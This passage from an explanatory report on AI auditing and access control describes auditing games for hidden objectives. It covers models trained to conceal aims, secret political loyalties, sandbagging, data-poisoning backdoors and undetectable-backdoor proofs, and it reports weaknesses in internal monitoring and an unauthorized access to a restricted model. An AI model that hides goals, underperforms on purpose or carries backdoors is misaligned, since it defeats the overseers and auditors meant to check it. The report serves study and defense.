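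A summary is easier to read than a long prompt, but it protects poorly against manipulation, because someone who hides a line in the prompt can also leave it out of the summary. Providing information about the prompt whenever the system is updated, which about 55% of survey respondents wanted, would help more. If the city had to announce every change to its prompt, even without publishing the wording, residents could check whether the rankings shifted on that date.

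### Clues in the results

Residents can also look for bias in who gets the money. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that organisations can cite fears about gaming or trade secrets to hide choices that serve their own interests. In a principal-agent problem, an agent (here the city) acts for a principal (the public) but has partly different interests. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that regulators should not accept an organisation's reasons for secrecy without scrutiny.

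Disclosure would start with error rates and the distribution of results across groups, which an organisation can publish without helping anyone game or copy its system. If one group did much worse than another, or if the errors mostly went in one direction, the organisation would have to explain why or disclose more. It could give different information to applicants, competitors and the general public.

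Suppose one district submits 90 of the city's 900 applications, and its projects are as good as everyone else's. On average it should win 10 of the 100 grants, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. If it wins 25, more than five standard deviations above the average, chance is a very poor explanation, and the city would have to show that the district's projects really were better. But if the official's secret line changes only three decisions in the district's favor, the district wins 13 grants, and it would win at least that many by chance in about one year out of five. The totals would also fail to reveal a backdoor that one applicant uses once a year.

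### Searching a model for a planted aim

To find a bias in the model, auditors may have to search for an aim without knowing what it is. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well such searches work. In these games, one team plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic had four teams look for a model's hidden aim. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found this aim. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

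Anthropic later had AI agents repeat the exercise. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended on tools for examining the model's internal calculations and for searching its training data. One agent, for example, examined the calculations, formed the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it in conversation with the model. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

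Sheshadri and colleagues tested more cases, using 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text, raised this to 58%. White-box tools raised success from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

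The best tools in this test were black-box, but they needed more access than a chat window provides. One made the model write the user's side of the conversation. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. White-box tools did badly partly because the investigator used them badly, sometimes asking generic questions even when it had relevant evidence. On the hardest group of models, the investigator succeeded only 22% of the time on average. An auditor of a real system would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was correct.

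A political manipulator might want a model that secretly serves one person. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open-weight model to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. A fixed set of black-box tests never exposed the loyalty when auditors did not know whom it served, even if they knew what set it off. When they knew the politician's name, the most successful test exposed it 17% of the time.

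An auditor could try every likely combination of politician and trigger, but with 50 possible politicians, 20 possible triggers and 20 automated audits of each pair, the search would take 20,000 audits.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random examples from each training set for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the training data was planted, five of the seven examples rated most concerning were planted. At 3.1%, this fell to one in three, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation. A more sophisticated attacker could write examples that look harmless.

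As well as hiding their aims, models can hide their abilities, which is known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal calculations, but they classified only one of the five correctly. The first team had given the three models that weren't sandbagging odd habits as a distraction, and the auditors wrongly flagged all three.

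The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two correctly. Retraining on a single correct answer brought out the hidden abilities. Because retraining sometimes improved the honest models as well, it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it.

Auditors did much better with models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A researcher with an automated auditing agent correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the most suspicious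 conversations. The researcher does similar audits for Anthropic, so an outsider might find this harder.

The people who set up an automated audit can also influence the result, even by accident. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied the background material given to the auditing model. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for cheating on programming tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read records of the target's earlier tests. In another pairing, giving the auditor an example of real software lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The material had no consistent effect on two other behaviours. A company could run several versions of an audit and publish the most favourable score, so readers need to know how many it ran and how it set them up.

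### What deeper access can settle

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than query a model. Black-box tests show how a model responds to inputs someone thought to try, but do little to help trace a fault to its cause. Casper and colleagues call for white-box access, which allows the same experiments as open weights, and "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

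The later tests most clearly support the call for training data, which helped auditors in both Anthropic's exercise and the secret-loyalty test. The evidence on white-box tools is mixed, but Lamerton and Roger did not try them, and the tools may work better for more capable investigators.

Outsiders can also manipulate a model through its training data, because developers collect much of it from the web. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, as Lamerton and Roger report. The number was about the same for every model size tested, although the largest models were trained on far more data. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed share of the training data.

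This backdoor only made the models produce nonsense, and more complex behaviour may be harder to plant. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to retrain a model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, but about 60,000 to instil the secret loyalty.

Spot checks would almost certainly miss 250 documents in a collection of 100 million. A random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any of them. In the secret-loyalty test, where 3.1% of the data was planted, a sample of the same size had a 96% chance of including at least one planted example.

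Access to the weights also has a proven limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For every test *D* that finishes in a feasible time:

|Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*)

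Here the test *D* outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored, and *n* is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key. As *n* grows, ε(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for any fixed *c*, so the test is hardly more likely to flag a backdoored model than a clean one.

The theorem has two versions, which hold under different conditions:

- **Against black-box auditors:** The trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Even an auditor who can query both the clean and the backdoored version cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. An auditor with the weights might still notice the addition.
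- **Against white-box auditors:** The backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers certain simple networks, in which the trainer draws some weights at random and trains only the rest. It assumes that particular mathematical problems, one of them related to modern encryption, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The auditor also cannot check how the trainer produced the random numbers.

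The white-box proof shows that, for some kinds of model, a clean inspection cannot rule out a backdoor. It does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, nor does it show that every backdoor is undetectable. In this version the trainer cheats only when drawing the random numbers, so the customer could prevent this by supplying the numbers and checking that the trainer used them. Observing the training can therefore reveal tampering that an inspection of the finished model would miss.

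### Checks on insiders

An organisation can control and record changes to a system in several ways. With a signed change log, everyone who edits the prompt, the weights or the training data adds a digital signature that only they can produce. The log then links each entry to the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *change*ᵢ, *signature*ᵢ)

H is a hash function, like the one in the city's digital envelope, and *h*ᵢ is the short string for entry *i*. If an official later alters an old entry, every string after it changes, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest string would notice. The log shows who made a harmful edit and when, but does not prevent it.

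Two-person approval can stop the edit, using software that installs a change only after a second authorised person has signed it. Babuschkin said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. By May there was a review process, but someone got around it, so the software has to enforce the rule in a way that no single employee can bypass.

The third check is proof of which model is running. A protected chip calculates a hash of the weights, prompt and program it has loaded, and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer placed inside. Outsiders compare the signed hash with that of the version that the organisation published or an auditor approved. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs remove that need but take much more computation.

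The table shows which checks would probably have caught each case. Nobody has tested the checks on these cases, so the entries are inferences from how the checks work and from xAI's accounts.

| Case | Check that would probably have caught it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025: line protecting Musk and Trump | Two-person approval | The second person objects |
| Grok, May 2025: political instruction | Two-person approval | One employee cannot bypass it |
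| Grok, July 2025: return of old instructions | Proof of the running version | It covers all the instructions the model receives |
| Grok 4: searches for Musk's views | None of the three | Testers have to ask the right questions |
| City official: line favouring one district | Two-person approval, or a signed log | The official chooses neither the approver nor the auditor |
| Supplier's engineer: backdoor planted in training | Two-person approval of training data and code | The reviewer recognises the planted material |
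| Outsider: 250 poisoned documents | None of the three | The developer has to screen all the data |

Proof of which version is running would not reveal the engineer's backdoor, because the approved model already contains it. A signed log would help investigators trace the backdoor to the engineer, but only if they already suspected something.

These checks are weakest against the head of an organisation, who can order two employees to approve a change and record it correctly in a log that outsiders never see. The city could reduce this risk by giving an independent auditor a copy of the log and the power to refuse changes. The auditor would need the expertise to recognise a harmful change and enough time to read every change before it took effect.

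## Do access controls hold, and whom do they shut out?

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone, so it gave the model to selected defenders. OpenAI had opened a programme for vetted defenders in February, and in June the US government began deciding who could use both companies' newest models. The record of these programmes shows how well controlled access works.

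### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company started with 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

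Members could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in shared code. They accessed it through Anthropic's interface or a cloud service, so they did not receive the weights. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover this use. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

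Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give members time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them working in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the newcomers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

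### Who should choose the defenders

OpenAI disagreed with hand-picking, arguing that a company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves and should admit people by objective criteria such as identity checks. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets individuals prove their identity and lets companies request access for a whole team. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less security work, and it later set out further tiers under the name Daybreak. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

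Anthropic chose the members itself partly because it wanted the model to go first to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. The other reason, it said in June, was that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to everyone.

A criminal can hold a valid passport, so an identity check mainly makes misuse easier to trace. Careful selection avoids some of this risk but reaches few people. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even at 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members would be about one in a thousand of those who need them.

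By October the two companies' methods had become more alike. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, announced the merger of Glasswing with a smaller programme that had loosened restrictions on the company's other models for vetted security teams. The combined programme has three tiers with published conditions, and individuals can apply for the lowest.

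### What each tier unlocks

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, though anyone can use them to review code or fix known flaws. They block less for verified users. The table combines the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with test results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). In the test, Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of 10 challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation.

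| Tier | Extra work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | – | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, investigating break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 46 blocked at some point, four succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
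| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | Not reported separately |

The lower tiers restrict the model a great deal, but the Red Team tier hardly restricted it on these tasks. The model succeeded 68% of the time in that tier and 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Filters still block some actions in this tier, such as deploying ransomware, but for most attacks the protection comes from knowing who the user is and being able to revoke their access.

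The test measured how far the model gets in each tier, but not how well the filters resist a user who tries to get around them, which is what matters when that user is a criminal with an ordinary account.

Approval depends on paperwork as well as skill. An individual needs a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, work order or client reference. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has delayed Red Team answers.

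The city's security staff could apply for Defense Access to investigate a break-in at the grants office. If the city hired a firm to stage a test attack, the firm would have to apply for Red Team Access and get separate approval to work for clients. An independent researcher who wanted to run the same test could not get Red Team Access.

Some organisations may be refused access for reasons they cannot change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they bring back the judgement that OpenAI objected to. Two equally skilled security teams can get different answers because they work under different governments.

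### Giving out results instead of access

Anthropic helps some defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 scans their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Security companies are building the model into their own products in the same way.

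This protection comes from limits on what the product can return, so it does not depend on a filter recognising bad intentions. The product could reach far more organisations than individual vetting could. But a description of an unfixed flaw is still useful to an attacker, so the product has to verify that customers own the code they submit. Work that nobody has turned into a product, such as tracing an unfamiliar intruder through a network, still requires direct access.

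### Outsiders on the first day

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, citing documents and an anonymous source. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

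The group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. To guess where the new model was, it used leaked data that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a company that helps AI developers with training. The data showed how Anthropic had handled earlier models.

No one has reported an attack resulting from the breach. The Decoder reports in *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

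The breach shows the weakness of security by obscurity. The model's location protected it only while nobody could guess it, and Anthropic's own habits made it guessable. The group then used valid credentials to get in. It still had access when the story appeared, about two weeks after the launch. Monitoring for misuse may not have helped much, since requests to build a website look innocent.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If 5,000 people had access (25 at each of 200 organisations) and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but a leak to hobbyists is not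 evidence of that.

A leaked login is much less serious than leaked weights, because Anthropic can cancel it. The harm depends on how quickly the company notices.

Anthropic's October rules would make this kind of entry harder, whether or not the breach prompted them. The two higher tiers require company accounts, devices that the organisation controls, background checks and a login method that protects against stolen passwords. They also cap the number of users, and an organisation that exceeds the cap loses the extra access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Defense Access had lighter requirements at first, but Anthropic is tightening its login rules from 15 December.

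Members generally also have to let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for abuse. If a defender's prompts describe its own unfixed flaws, those records are another thing for attackers to steal. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced in September to monitor for misuse automatically without retaining the data itself. Under the planned version for verified defenders, eligible organisations could store the records in cloud systems they control.

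### Copying a model through its answers

People with a legitimate-looking account can also copy some of a model's capabilities. Distillation needs only the model's answers, so a competitor can collect them as a paying customer. If the developer refuses to serve the competitor, the competitor can open accounts with false details.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

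That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through normal work, so a limit on each account would do little. The developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are coordinated, for instance from shared payment details or nearly identical requests.

The numbers come from a company that competes with the three it accused, and they count exchanges without measuring how much ability the copies gained. Still, they show that terms of service and a ban on certain customers cannot keep a determined company from using a hosted model. Glasswing probably protects better against distillation than an open interface does, because a stranger cannot create thousands of accounts for a model that only approved organisations can query.

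Developers also make a model's output less useful for copying the model. Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and this text is valuable training material because it shows how to solve a problem, not just the result. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning since it released its first such model, o1, in 2024, and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. It shows users a summary instead. Anthropic's recent models also provide summaries.

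Customers pay for this reasoning but cannot read it. If the city's model ranked a strong project near the bottom, a summary might leave out the step where the model misread the budget, making the mistake harder for staff to trace. Honest users lose this information every time, and the benefit of hiding it goes mainly to the developer. Hiding the reasoning slows distillation but does not prevent it, because someone copying the model can still train on its answers.

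### The June restrictions

Until June, the companies decided who could use their models. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if the companies agreed. Ten days later, the government gave Anthropic a binding order.

Officials had reason to take the models' abilities seriously. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during testing, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

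The order of 12 June used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government learned of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality, so Americans lost both models too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check where their users come from.

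Some early users of the older Mythos Preview kept their access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos among them, and ENISA among those cut off.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

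Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one with "no law" and "no process". Critics make the same complaint about companies that judge their own applicants, but it is more serious when the government chooses, because a defender whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, while a government order can block access to both.

Security specialists doubted that the restriction made anyone safer. More than 100 of them, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift it. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open ones, for security audits. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models,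 including Chinese ones, also posed.

The specialists' argument is a version of the marginal-risk test. If attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, an order that removes one model mainly harms the people who were using it for defence. The specialists may have had commercial reasons to want the model back, but Anthropic also reported that weaker models could find the flaws the bypass had revealed.

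### Europe's wait for access

Accounts differ on what access ENISA had to Mythos before the order. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reports that ENISA received the model at the start of June, which would make it the first EU body to do so. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes an offer in late May, followed by months of negotiations over the type and scope of access that were complicated by the US restrictions.

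By 10 September ENISA, Europe's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original. ENISA spent about three months without a tool that Cisco and Dragos could use.

The European Commission said in June that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and took the episode as a reason to rely less on foreign technology, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Counting blocked users would not capture this drawback of access controls. A government that expects to lose access at short notice has a strong reason to prefer an open-weight model, even a weaker one, because nobody can switch it off.

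The US government still takes part in these decisions, reviewing every new applicant for Specialized Access together with Anthropic. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used.

### How long a restriction matters

A restriction on one model loses much of its value once attackers can download another that is just as capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up by July 2026.

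Epoch's figure is a year old and measures general ability, so it may not hold for attacks on software. In June, Anthropic estimated that other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months, which would be between December 2026 and June 2027. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the gap in cyber ability was narrowing.

The PHP emergency provides more recent evidence. Six months after Glasswing began, the three open-weight models in Hacktron's experiment failed where Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos Preview, the model released in April, so the experiment does not show that open-weight models were still behind Mythos Preview. But it does suggest that open-weight models can lag further behind on difficult attacks than the three months measured on general tests.

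Defenders have to do all their work within this period, including getting users to install the fixes. More than half of exposed PHP servers still lacked the October fix four weeks after its release. If open-weight models take six months to catch up and a member spends five of them finding and repairing a flaw, its customers have one month to update.

A longer lag would make controlled access more valuable, but it would also prolong the disadvantage for everyone without access. When a developer restricts each new model and releases the previous one, the public is always one version behind the chosen group.

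### Did the head start reduce harm?

Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some partners. The data comes from 33 reports and is uneven because organisations sorted their findings in different ways.

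These totals include all flaws found, whether or not they have been repaired. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic started a free scanning service for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

Some of the benefit reaches people outside the programme. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and the fixes protect everyone who installs the update. Fixes to other widely used software, such as operating systems, help in the same way. But they don't repair a booking system that a small hospital wrote for itself, and Lindner warned that smaller companies might be least able to keep up with attackers who use AI. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when safeguards blocked much of its work on a real intrusion.

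Whether the head start was worth these exclusions depends on how many attacks it prevented, which nobody has measured. About 50 organisations joined Glasswing in April and 150 in June, so researchers could estimate this by comparing break-ins at the first group with those at similar organisations that had to wait.

Such a comparison would need many more cases than two months can supply. Suppose 2 of 50 early members suffered a serious break-in, compared with 5 of 50 similar non-members. Even if access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 44% of the time. The comparison would also understate the benefit, because non-members run some of the code that members repaired.

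Researchers could get more data by tracking individual flaws. They could use decoy servers, like the ones that recorded the PHP attacks, to see whether attackers later tried to exploit flaws that members had already fixed. An attempt against a flaw that members had fixed months earlier would be good evidence that the head start prevented harm, provided most users had installed the fix. If attackers rarely tried to exploit these flaws, the head start would have prevented less harm than the number of flaws found suggests.

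The burden on applicants and approved users is easier to record. Developers could publish how many applicants they refuse and why, how long approval takes, and how often filters interrupt approved work. They could also report how many accounts they closed for abuse and how long each abuser had access before anyone noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI already need most of this information to run their programmes.

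## What outsiders must see to check a safety claim

A company's figures about itself are more credible if someone else can check them. The largest AI developers now publish long reports arguing that their models are safe enough to use, but they leave parts out for security or commercial reasons. Readers can check whether the argument is coherent and can repeat some tests on a released model. For everything else, they have to trust the company or an outsider who has seen more.

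METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has been that outsider for several of Anthropic's reports. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two claims from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

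### The October review of misalignment risk

The first claim was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument into eight smaller claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities they could hide from testers and that monitoring inside the company would probably prevent much of the harm from a misaligned model.

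Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they did not have the deeper access that Anthropic has since offered to independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

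Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reassurance is therefore temporary, because the next models will be more capable.

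The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made METR more pessimistic about the monitoring, because they suggested it was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. They could follow the eight claims and test some of them on released models, but could not test the monitoring or the unreleased models that the report also covers.

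Withholding such examples can be justified, because a list of what the monitoring misses would help a dishonest employee or a misaligned model that can read the web. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, METR reports. Publishing those before Anthropic had fixed them would have been reckless. In October the public got the conclusion without the examples, which is about as much as it could safely have, but publishing even the conclusion depended on Anthropic not using its veto.

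### The November assessment of research speed

The second claim was about how much AI is speeding up AI research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about 11 weeks of work with the company's data.

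This time Anthropic gave METR far more than one document. According to a summary reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, it withheld relevant information even from METR because it considered the material too sensitive.

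METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with considerable uncertainty.

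METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. Anthropic kept the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the agreed terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

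METR acknowledges that this leaves the public relying on its judgement much more than is ideal for such an important question. Readers cannot weigh the missing evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were themselves unsure how to combine it into a single picture.

METR's work on bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or computing power, shows how much such details can matter. METR found none likely to block progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of several possible bottlenecks more than once as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. A reader with a fraction of the evidence has little reason to be confident either way, given that specialists with weeks of access kept revising their opinion.

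Outsiders could also analyze the public data correctly and still miss an acceleration in progress. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

### One estimate in two versions

METR also compared the public version of the August report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's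 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public version gave readers a limit on a question that the private version treated as open, though the two do not contradict each other. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy ties extra precautions to how much AI accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

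The public wording does not appear to have protected anything. A rival would learn nothing about how to train a model from knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether its speed-up was slightly below or slightly above two. Three months later Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two, so the figure itself is very unlikely to have been dangerous.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found a smaller problem of the same kind. It examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that someone with only the summary could not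 find.

The February report also shows the difference between redacting evidence and omitting it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, there were no specific redactions to comment on, yet METR relied heavily on non-public evidence and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Unlike a redaction, an omission does not show readers that something is missing.

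### Reasons and pretexts

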